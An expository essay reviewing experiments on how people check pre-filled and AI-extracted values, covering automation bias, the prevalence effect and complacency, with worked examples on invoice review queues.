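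Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, solved that problem by making up the incomes. They recruited 554 working people in Britain for an online task. Each played a taxpayer with two self-employment incomes, some rent and some expenses, and filed a return. Participants kept their income after a 40% tax, converted into real money. The chance of an audit was never more than 10%, and anyone caught was fined half the unpaid tax. The experimenters set these numbers so that cheating would pay on average.

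Each participant received one of seven versions of the form. When the field for self-employment income was empty, 75% of participants entered the right figure, compared with 99% when the right figure was already there. Correct pre-filling prevents mistakes, as the American experts' results also suggest.

In another version, the form left out one of the two incomes, so the pre-filled figure was too low. More people underpaid than with an empty field, and 27 of the 43 underpayers had left the wrong figure alone. They gained by leaving it, so they could have been either careless or dishonest. Fonseca and Grimshaw conclude that most of the underpayment was deliberate, because only 15 of the 43 had accepted the low figure and reported everything else honestly. The others had misreported elsewhere or had entered a wrong figure of their own.

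Even the 15 may not have been careless. People tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, and a taxpayer who wouldn't type a false income may be willing to leave one in place. Reviewers of invoices rarely profit from an error, but they may also feel less to blame for one they leave in place. If the wholesaler's total turns out to be wrong, the reviewer who ticked it can point out that the software filled it in.

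The version with a figure that was too high is more useful for judging a review queue, because participants could only lose by accepting it. The form counted one of the incomes twice. In this group, 40% (35 people) declared too much income, and 28 of them, roughly a third of the group, had left the pre-filled figure unchanged. Accepting it cost about £5, judging by the tax and exchange rates, when average earnings from the task were just under £30. They could have corrected the error, and the form even listed the separate amounts behind the total, including the repeated one.

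Those 28 people spent an average of 139 seconds on the return, about as long as honest participants whose form was right. The seven who changed the figure and still overpaid took 274 seconds. The quick finishers probably didn't compare the figure with their income. But more than half of the participants in this group did not overpay, so many people resist a pre-filled number when their own money is at stake.

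Fonseca and Grimshaw also tried locking the field whose pre-filled value was too low, so that participants had to tick a box before editing it. This was meant to make them stop and think. Fewer people filed a fully correct return than when the field was open, and those who did took 56 seconds longer. The drop in correct returns was only just statistically significant, but it fits the effort principle, which predicts that a small obstacle to making a correction will reduce the number of corrections.

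### When two reviewers agree because they saw the same suggestion

Researchers who train or test language software need large collections of text in which people have marked features such as drug names in medical notes. To save time, they often have a program make the first marks and ask people to correct them. This practice, called pre-annotation, is very similar to reviewing extracted fields.

Beck and colleagues point out a weakness in the evidence that pre-filling values produces good data. Several studies, including work by Lingren and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, measured quality by how often two annotators agreed. Agreement is a reasonable measure when two people work from the bare text, because independent people seldom make the same mistake, but it can overstate quality when both start from the same suggestions.

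The columns below show the size of the effect in an example with 1,000 invoice fields. In the first, the software gets 100 fields wrong. Two reviewers check its values separately, and each correctly fixes a random half of the errors. In the second, two clerks key the fields from the page, and each makes 50 random mistakes. All four people therefore end up with 95% of their fields right.

| | Two reviewers who see the software's values | Two clerks who key from the page |
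|---|---|---|
| Errors each person leaves | 50 | 50 |
| Fields on which the two agree | 950 | about 900 |
| Agreed fields that are wrong | 25 | 3 at most |

The reviewers agree on 95% of fields and the clerks on 90%, so the reviewers look better, although everyone is equally accurate. If a third person then settled every disagreement correctly, the reviewers' data would still contain 25 errors and the clerks' data three or fewer. Two reviewers who confirmed every value without reading it would agree on all 1,000 fields and leave all 100 errors.

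The assumption that each reviewer catches a random half of the errors is generous, because both will tend to miss the more plausible ones. If both missed the same 50, they would agree on every field with 5% of the fields wrong. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa don't remove the problem, because they adjust for agreement by chance, and these reviewers agree because they saw the same pre-filled value.

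Shared suggestions also change the kind of error that remains. Citing a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, Beck and colleagues report that the errors left after pre-annotation are more systematic, while people working without suggestions make more random ones. Lyberg explains that random coding errors partly cancel out in a table, because some people are wrongly left out of a category while others are wrongly put in it, but systematic errors can seriously distort the totals. In the print shop's accounts, typing slips would make some invoices too high and others too low, and much of the difference would cancel out over a year. But if the software keeps putting the net amount in the total field and reviewers keep confirming it, the recorded cost of every affected invoice taxed at the wholesaler's rate will be a sixth too low.

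## An experiment on checking AI-extracted figures

An experiment by Beck and colleagues comes much closer to a review queue than the coding and tax studies do. The researchers asked 2,784 US residents to compare emissions figures with tables from company reports, and told them that an AI had extracted the figures. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to do short online tasks. A preprint appeared in September 2025, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in April 2026.

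### One figure on each screen

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from their own buildings, factories and vehicles, Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat they buy, and Scope 3 covers the rest of their supply chain, such as business travel and purchased goods. Sustainability reports usually list these figures by year in a table.

Each screen showed one such table and a sentence like "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Participants had to click "Correct" or "Incorrect". The foot of the screen listed the rules for a valid figure, which had to cover the whole company, belong to one of the scopes, and be an absolute amount in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

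The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without using an AI, so that they could decide which ones would be wrong and how. They imitated mistakes that GPT-4, a large language model, had made on similar reports. Some errors were altered digits, such as 523 instead of the table's 533 in the example shown in *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of slides for survey researchers. Other errors were numbers from the wrong cell of the table, which belonged to a different year or scope. The remaining errors broke one of the reporting rules.

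After three screens of instructions and two examples, everyone saw the same ten tables. The same three always came first, and the other seven followed in random order. The suggestions were wrong for four of those seven tables and right for three.

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they clicked "Incorrect", while the others only had to click. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half of all participants were offered a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. Because the first three screens were part of the experiment's conditions, the main results cover only the last seven.

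### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82% of the altered digits and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise.

The results for altered digits and wrong cells are closer than one might expect, given that a number from the wrong cell does appear on the page. But wrong cells were fairly easy to spot in the experiment, because the question named the year and the scope and the table had headings for both. The print shop's reviewer has less help if her screen says "Total" and the invoice has one line marked "Total net" and another marked "Amount due". Her error may be more like the ones that broke the reporting rules.

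Tossing a coin would have caught half of the rule-breaking errors, so most of the people who missed them had probably looked at the table and believed the wrong figure was right, rather than guessed. However, the 31% may rest on a single table, because Beck and colleagues name two tables with notably low accuracy, from JetBlue and BlackBerry, and the BlackBerry suggestion was correct.

Only 21% of participants accepted that correct suggestion. To recognise it as right, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid, and the market-based method uses those of the suppliers the company has contracts with. The rules on the example screen describe Scope 2 only as emissions from purchased electricity, so reading them more carefully would not have helped much.

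Deference to the AI does not easily explain the BlackBerry result, since people who deferred would have accepted the figure. On the hardest tables, participants seem to have misunderstood the rules and relied on their own reading of them, even when it led them to accept a wrong value or reject a right one.

Participants judged between 66% and 68% of the suggestions correctly, a measure Beck and colleagues call accuracy. Someone who clicked "Incorrect" every time would have scored 57%, because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If the four errors were an altered digit, a wrong year, a wrong scope and a broken rule, participants caught about 67% of them on average. In that case, they must also have rejected about a third of the correct suggestions, though most of these rejections would have come from the BlackBerry table. They would have accepted the other two correct suggestions about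 nine times in ten.

The average catch rate depends on the mix of errors, which the researchers chose. If better software stopped altering digits and picking wrong cells but still misapplied the reporting rules, the catch rate would fall from about two-thirds to about one-third, even though reviewers were just as attentive.

Beck and colleagues count an error as caught if the participant clicked "Incorrect", whatever value they typed afterwards. The share of errors that participants would have replaced with the right figure may therefore be lower than these catch rates.

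### Having to type the right value

Confirming a value on UiPath's screen takes two keystrokes, and correcting one takes longer. The typing condition tests whether this kind of difference affects which values people accept.

Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the researchers had predicted, and rejected fewer of the right ones. Beck and colleagues describe this as a weak tendency to avoid work. They compare it to a familiar problem in surveys, where respondents learn which answers lead to follow-up questions and start to avoid them. The death-certificate verifiers who had to retype every record they changed had a similar reason to leave codes unchanged.

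The requirement's effect on accuracy is less clear. In the preprint, average accuracy was 68% for people who had to type and 66% for people who didn't, a gap that would arise by chance about 3% of the time if typing made no difference. But the preprint's regression, which also accounts for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and attitudes to AI, found no change in accuracy, because the fall in wrongly rejected values offset the rise in wrongly accepted ones. The journal abstract by Beck and colleagues reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors, but not how typing affected accuracy. None of these results shows that typing made people less accurate overall.

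If the two-point gain in accuracy is real, effort can't fully explain it. People who only wanted to avoid typing would accept more suggestions, right or wrong, and since four were wrong and three were right, that would usually lower accuracy. A two-point gain across seven suggestions is 14 points in total, which can only have come from the three right ones. Overcorrection must therefore have fallen by nearly five points on average, and by more if undercorrection rose. People who had to supply the right figure may have looked for it and sometimes found that the AI's figure was right. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

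A typing requirement would have a different effect in a real queue, where most values are right. If it lowered reviewers' rejection rate by five percentage points for both wrong and right values, accuracy in the experiment would fall by less than one point. In a queue of 10,000 fields with 200 errors, ten more errors would get through, but reviewers would wrongly reject 490 fewer fields. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what happens to a rejected field. If the reviewer replaces a right value with a wrong one, avoiding those 490 rejections matters a great deal. If a colleague checks the field and restores the value, avoiding them only saves time.

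Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the job, with one group judging the suggestions and another correcting those the first group rejects. At the print shop, the reviewer would press one key to reject 1,840.00, and a second person would find the right total. Rejecting a value would then be as easy as accepting it. The study did not test the whole arrangement, but the participants who only had to click did the first half. They caught more errors than the others but also raised more false alarms, so the second person would need to be good at recognising when a rejected value was right.

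### Early errors, a bonus and time

Beck and colleagues expected the first three suggestions to shape people's opinion of the AI. They cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their experiment, participants treated the next seven suggestions much the same whether the first three had been right or wrong. Those who had seen wrong ones rejected slightly more correct values, but the difference could be due to chance.

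The researchers suggest that people may have firm beliefs about AI that a few examples can't change, or may judge each table separately. The study's design may also have contributed. The preprint describes no feedback during the task, so anyone who accepted a wrong figure at the start would have thought the AI was right. And because four of the next seven suggestions were wrong, participants who began with three right ones soon had a chance to notice errors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a reviewer would behave after seeing hundreds of correctly extracted invoices in a row, which is closer to the long runs of reliable output in laboratory studies of automation.

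The bonus had no clear effect either. It may have been too small, since a typical participant had about a one in ten chance of winning £0.75, worth 7.5 pence on average or about 4% of the fixed payment. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was hard. Extra pay can't help someone who doesn't know the difference between the two kinds of Scope 2 emissions. Some earlier studies of performance pay in online tasks found more engagement, while others found no effect.

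Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three screens and 48 seconds on each of the others. At an average of 55 seconds per figure, checking the 27 main fields of an invoice would take about 25 minutes, far longer than a company is likely to allow. People given less time might well have caught fewer errors.

Participants spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones, and no longer on the tables they judged correctly than on those they got wrong. Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. But in the regression, which divides participants into four groups by time, people who took longer were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong values, although they also rejected more right ones. Both results could be true if a few people left the screen open while doing something else, because their very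 long times could hide a relationship that exists among everyone else.

### People who like AI

The clearest difference was between people with different attitudes to AI. The researchers asked 3,187 people six questions about AI and automation a week before the main task, so that the survey would be less likely to influence how they did it. Only 1,230 of them (39%) came back to check the tables, and the researchers recruited the other 1,554 participants without a survey.

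Among participants who answered the survey questions, those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. The more sceptical half rejected more values, both correct and wrong. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions, and they call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. Participants without survey answers performed much like those who viewed AI more favourably.

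The researchers assigned the typing requirement at random but could not assign attitudes, so these results do not show that making someone more sceptical would make them a better checker. People who distrust AI may differ in other ways that affect how they check a table, such as how comfortable they are with numbers.

The high error rate also favoured the sceptics. When four out of seven suggestions are wrong, being quick to click "Incorrect" raises a reviewer's score even if they are no better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. In a queue with 2% errors, the same habit would mostly produce false alarms. Sceptical reviewers would probably still catch more errors there, but they might not leave the data more accurate overall.

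Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate their own systems. A company could have the same problem if it asks the people who chose the extraction software to judge how well it works.

### What people would have done with an empty field

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't include a group that worked without suggestions, so the catch rates don't show how much the suggestions influenced participants. The suggestion may have swayed the 69% who accepted a figure that broke the reporting rules, or they may have misunderstood the rules and would have typed the same figure themselves.

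If a second group had worked with empty fields and well over 31% of them had entered the right figure, the suggestion would seem to have substantially reduced accuracy.

The tables came from an earlier project, which does not provide this comparison. *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of verified emissions figures from 139 company reports. Its two reviewers, who were trained but were not experts in emissions reporting, also started from suggestions. They separately checked and corrected figures that GPT-4 had extracted. They had no suggestions to follow when they added figures that GPT-4 had missed. The article gives no separate accuracy rate for these additions, though the published data mark which records people added by hand.

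The project does show that the task is difficult. The team sent 56 of the 139 reports to experts because the two checkers disagreed about something or asked for help. Two pairs of experts, all specialists in accounting, economics or finance, then reviewed each of these reports, and the pairs disagreed on at least one figure in 28 of them. Even the non-experts had attended two training meetings and practised in between, whereas the participants in the later experiment had three screens of instructions. Many of those participants may well have got the harder figures wrong even if they had started from an empty field.

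The same project supplied the answer key for the experiment. For the 83 reports that did not go to experts, the team accepted a figure as verified when both checkers agreed on it. Both had started from GPT-4's figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The team says it doesn't know how far its annotators tended to confirm what the model or an earlier annotator had entered, and advises users with doubts to keep to the reports that experts reviewed. The risk of missed errors is probably small for the ten tables in the experiment, because the researchers examined each one when they wrote the suggestions. It is greater for anyone who uses the full set to measure an extraction model's accuracy.

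### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

Beck and colleagues attributed every suggestion to an AI, so their study can't show whether people would have treated figures from a human colleague differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise, along with a list showing which of the five parts were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four parts right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with only one part right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an algorithm had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

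Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points away.

| Mark of 5 was | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, algorithm's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 more (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.11 less (0.63 less to 0.41 more) |

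When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. The study reports a 22% larger gap, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the colleague group's average gap of 1.38. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20, or about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds can make the estimate more precise, but the effect is modest either way.

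The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a separate test, the effect of the label did differ between harsh and lenient marks.

For a review queue, the distances in both groups may matter more than the difference between them. Teachers who saw a colleague's harsh mark removed, on average, only about half of its three-point error, even though the list they had was enough to work out the right answer. The wrong mark may have pulled their marks towards it, but they may also have had their own ideas about what the work deserved. Many teachers are reluctant to give a 2, and some wrote in their comments that illness, learning difficulties or a child's family situation should affect a mark. Like Beck and colleagues, the researchers had no group that judged the same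 work without a mark already in place, so they can't separate these explanations. The average distance also doesn't show whether half of the teachers left the 5 unchanged or all of them moved it partway.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the algorithm's harsh marks stand because they saw it as competent. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's ability only after they had entered a mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit the mark. The researchers also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with teachers deferring to the algorithm because it seemed more able. The experiment does establish that the label changed the marks, because the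 researchers assigned it at random.

The effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were younger than 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. It was too small to distinguish from zero among teachers who were older, had only a first degree, taught science or mathematics, or were less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the confidence intervals for some groups overlap. The age pattern was similar in the emissions experiment, where participants under 35 accepted more wrong values than older ones.

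Sceptics of AI caught more errors in the emissions experiment, but hiring reviewers who say they distrust AI may still be a poor safeguard. The Greek teachers were not enthusiastic about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average belief that AI can grade fairly was almost exactly zero, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03. Yet on average they corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an algorithm had given it.

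## What happens to vigilance when errors become rare

In the emissions experiment, four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. With good extraction software, a reviewer may see one wrong value in fifty, or one in a thousand, and banks have begun to worry about how people check when errors are that rare. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026), Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school says, "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error." Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives with 27%. Ryan Hildebrand, an executive at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, says AI output is now so good that he can see why people might not verify it as they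 should.

The people quoted in the report offer opinions about a risk, and none of them gives a catch rate. Catch rates might fall as software improves for three reasons. People miss things that rarely appear, even when no machine is involved. They also pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. And the remaining errors may be harder to see than the ones the software has stopped making. All three can happen at once, but they don't have the same effect on the number of errors left.

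### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, like X-rays of luggage, and asked whether a tool was among them. Reducing the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

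Many later studies have found the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate of untrained people at 40% or more when a tenth or fewer of the pictures contain a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists, US airport security officers, and drivers looking out for hazards.

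Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Suppose every field makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong fields raise more suspicion on average, but a correct date can look odd and a wrong total can look normal. The reviewer rejects a value when her suspicion passes some threshold. If she raises the threshold, she rejects fewer correct values but also catches fewer wrong ones.

How much evidence a reviewer should require before she objects to a field depends on how common errors are. A field that looks slightly odd is probably wrong if half of all fields are wrong, but probably right if only one in a hundred is, because many more correct fields could then look odd by chance. To leave as few errors as possible, she should object only when the evidence for an error outweighs the odds against one. If *e* is the share of fields that are wrong, those odds are (1 − *e*)/*e*, which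 is 19 to 1 at a 5% error rate and 99 to 1 at 1%.

If the impressions in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the best threshold lies this far above the average right field:

*d*/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)/*d*

The table applies this to a reviewer who can tell right fields from wrong ones fairly well (*d* = 3), assuming that she corrects every wrong value she rejects and introduces an error whenever she rejects a right one.

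| Fields wrong on arrival | Wrong fields caught | Right fields rejected | Errors left in 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 6.7% | 668 |
| 5% | 70% | 0.66% | 213 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.12% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 21% | 0.007% | 9 |

The reviewer's catch rate falls from 93% to 21%, although her eyesight, knowledge and effort never change. The number of errors left still falls at every step. If she had kept her old threshold each time, that number would have stayed the same or fallen by less, and she raises the threshold only because doing so leaves fewer errors. A reviewer who adjusts her threshold sensibly will therefore look less and less vigilant as the software improves, but this adjustment alone can't cause better software to leave more errors.

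Real searchers partly fit this account. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that when targets are rare, people usually report fewer of them correctly and raise fewer false alarms, as a higher threshold predicts. But they also stop looking sooner when they haven't found anything. Cox contrasts this with another effect, in which people begin to count borderline cases as targets once clear ones become rare. A reviewer who did that would start correcting harmless differences in spacing or date format.

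Researchers disagree about what else goes wrong when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and most of the problem went away. They concluded that searchers who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and that many misses are slips of the hand by people who did see the target. Haste doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because forcing slower answers didn't help when Wolfe and others tried it, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Of the seven changes they made to the task, which also included searching in pairs, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms.

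Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of pictures. They blame most of the misses on attention drifting away from the task. A reviewer whose mind wanders may tick fields without reading them, which also lowers both her catch rate and her false alarms. If she ticks a third of the fields blindly, both fall by about a third. In the table, however, going from 5% to 1% cuts the catch rate by less than a third and the false alarms by more than four-fifths.

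Checking a field is easier than searching luggage in one respect, because the reviewer knows which value she is looking for and can often see where the software found it. The prevalence effect may therefore be smaller for an invoice number than these experiments suggest. Looking for a discount that the software failed to extract is much more like searching a bag. The searchers in these experiments also weren't shown a proposed answer, so any tendency to accept a pre-filled value would add to the prevalence effect.

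Older research on vigilance is a poorer guide to invoice review, because an invoice stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out the same difference for medical images, since the older experiments used brief signals that a person could miss by looking away.

Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors in general. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. If rarity explains much of the gap, an overall error rate of 2% may be a misleading guide to how alert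 reviewers are to a fraudulent change of bank account, which the print shop might see once in several thousand invoices.

### Watching a reliable system less

None of the searchers above was supervising a machine. The best-known experiments on supervising automation come from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

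After about 20 minutes, people detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it changed. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

The main result of this experiment compares automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied, though later writers often cite it as evidence that people watch better automation less closely. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. The result may apply to a queue in which the software reads every supplier's documents about equally well, since reviewers would never see a run of errors that reminded them to check.

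A clerk who only reviews invoices resembles the people who only monitored and may stay alert, while a bookkeeper who confirms invoices between phone calls is more like the people who also had to fly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, also gives attention a central role in both automation bias and complacency.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulator by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays. The studies also tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse with experience and when the displays were more demanding.

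Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, seems to describe the same two studies. It also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored worse overall. Similarly, in the emissions experiment, people who liked AI accepted more wrong figures.

These designs can't fully separate the effects of trust and rarity. As automation becomes more reliable, its failures also become rarer, and a single failure in three sessions is extremely rare. Someone who misses it may trust the system too much, or may miss rare events of any kind. To isolate trust, an experimenter would have to give people different experiences of a machine and then show everyone the same errors at the same rate. Beck and colleagues did this on a small scale and found little effect, but their three early screens may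 have been too few, since complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the simulator.

The simulator also differs from a review queue in that nothing forces a pilot to look at a particular gauge, whereas a review screen shows each field and requires the reviewer to tick it. This probably helps reviewers catch errors, but only if they read the field before ticking it.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

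In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua directly tested whether people do worse with a better system. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website and gave each one 44 job applications, built from an international survey that tested mathematical ability. The recruiters had to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview, and more accurate decisions earned them a bonus of up to $20.

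He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. After he excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained. The figures below come from his regressions, which adjust for the recruiters' backgrounds.

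| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's recommendation | n/a | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups opened nearly the same number of sections of the application, so those with the weaker AI may have thought longer rather than read more.

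The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence into a ten-point score. The weaker AI raised this score by 0.29 and the stronger one by 0.08, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

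*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 retrospective by the HBS AI Institute, Harvard Business School's research centre on AI, calls the experiment's results "clear and striking". It still cites the experiment as a 2022 working paper. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, citing "a weak treatment and a p-value scraping under 0.05". Apart from the percentages, the instructions for the two AIs differed in only a few words, such as "very well" instead of "well". He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

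Collins also points out that the stronger AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters who could overrule it brought that down to 74%. Even the recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong followed it on only 85% of applications, and got about 85% right.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught. On a yes-or-no question, a recruiter is right if she follows a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so the share of correct decisions and the share that matched the AI together determine how often recruiters caught errors and how often they rejected correct recommendations. By this estimate, recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors and rejected 31% of its correct recommendations. With the stronger AI, they caught about 52% and rejected 22%. In 10,000 applications, recruiters would miss about 140 of the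 weaker AI's errors and about 730 of the stronger AI's. But they would overrule roughly 500 fewer correct recommendations from the stronger AI, which nearly offsets the additional missed errors.

That looks like a large loss of vigilance, but a 95% catch rate is hard to believe when recruiters working alone got only 72% of decisions right. The 53% agreement with the weaker AI in the table is also oddly low, because a recruiter who ignored that AI completely would have matched it about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. The data on following the AI may not mean quite what they appear to.

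Dell'Acqua's theory is easier to apply to a review queue than his data. In his model, a worker can either make an effort to find the right answer or accept the machine's, and makes the effort only when the machine's signal leaves them in enough doubt. A more precise machine leaves them in doubt less often. If effort always finds the right answer, combined accuracy is perfect with a useless machine, because the worker always makes the effort, and with a perfect machine, but lower in between. Accuracy can still dip in between if effort sometimes fails, though it is then no longer perfect with a useless machine.

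A simple example shows how this could happen at the print shop. Suppose that checking a field takes the reviewer one unit of effort, that a check always finds an error, and that she minds leaving an error as much as spending 100 units of effort. Checking is then worth it to her only if more than 1% of the fields are wrong. She checks every field and leaves no errors when 2% are wrong, but checks none when 0.9% are wrong, which leaves 90 errors in 10,000 fields. To get her to check at 0.9%, the shop would have to make her mind each error as much as spending 111 units, and at 0.1%, 1,000 units.

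*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, reports a similar result by Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Better software can backfire because these supervisors also want to save themselves work, whereas the reviewer who raised her threshold wanted only to leave few errors. In the American Banker report, Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer likewise says that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

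Judging mathematical ability from a CV differs greatly from checking an invoice because the answer isn't on the page, so a recruiter who looks harder may still be wrong. Even the stronger AI was wrong far more often than good extraction software is. The result on time probably applies to extraction review better than the result on accuracy does.

### The errors that better software leaves

The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. In the emissions experiment, people caught only 31% of the errors that broke the reporting rules. Other recent tests on AI output also found that people miss subtle errors more often.

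*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate videos of teaching, and reports a test in which experts said how far they agreed with the AI's ratings. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

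*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A manager who tracked only review times and reviewers' reported confidence would have seen an improvement.

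Errors also remain in cases that are hard for everyone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One group of people answered with help based on the model's two leading answers, and another answered without it. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

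In both the teaching test and the test on low-confidence questions, the AI was wrong much more often than extraction software usually is. Planted errors made up about a quarter of the ratings in the teaching test, and the AI got 62% of the low-confidence questions wrong. These tests therefore show how the kind of error affects people, but not how people respond when errors are rare.

Better software may leave errors that are easier to spot. If an upgrade eliminates mix-ups between net and gross amounts and leaves only misread smudged scans, the remaining errors may come with low OCR confidence, and the review screen will mark them in red. The reviewer's catch rate might then rise. An organisation can check whether its remaining errors are easier to spot by sorting errors by kind before and after an upgrade.

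### When better software leaves more errors

All three causes work through the catch rate, so a single condition covers them. Let *e*₁ and *c*₁ be the share of wrong fields and the catch rate with the old software, and *e*₂ and *c*₂ the same with the new software. If nobody spoils a right value, the shares of fields still wrong after review are *e*₁(1 − *c*₁) and *e*₂(1 − *c*₂). The new software therefore leaves more errors only if

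(1 − *c*₂)/(1 − *c*₁) > *e*₁/*e*₂

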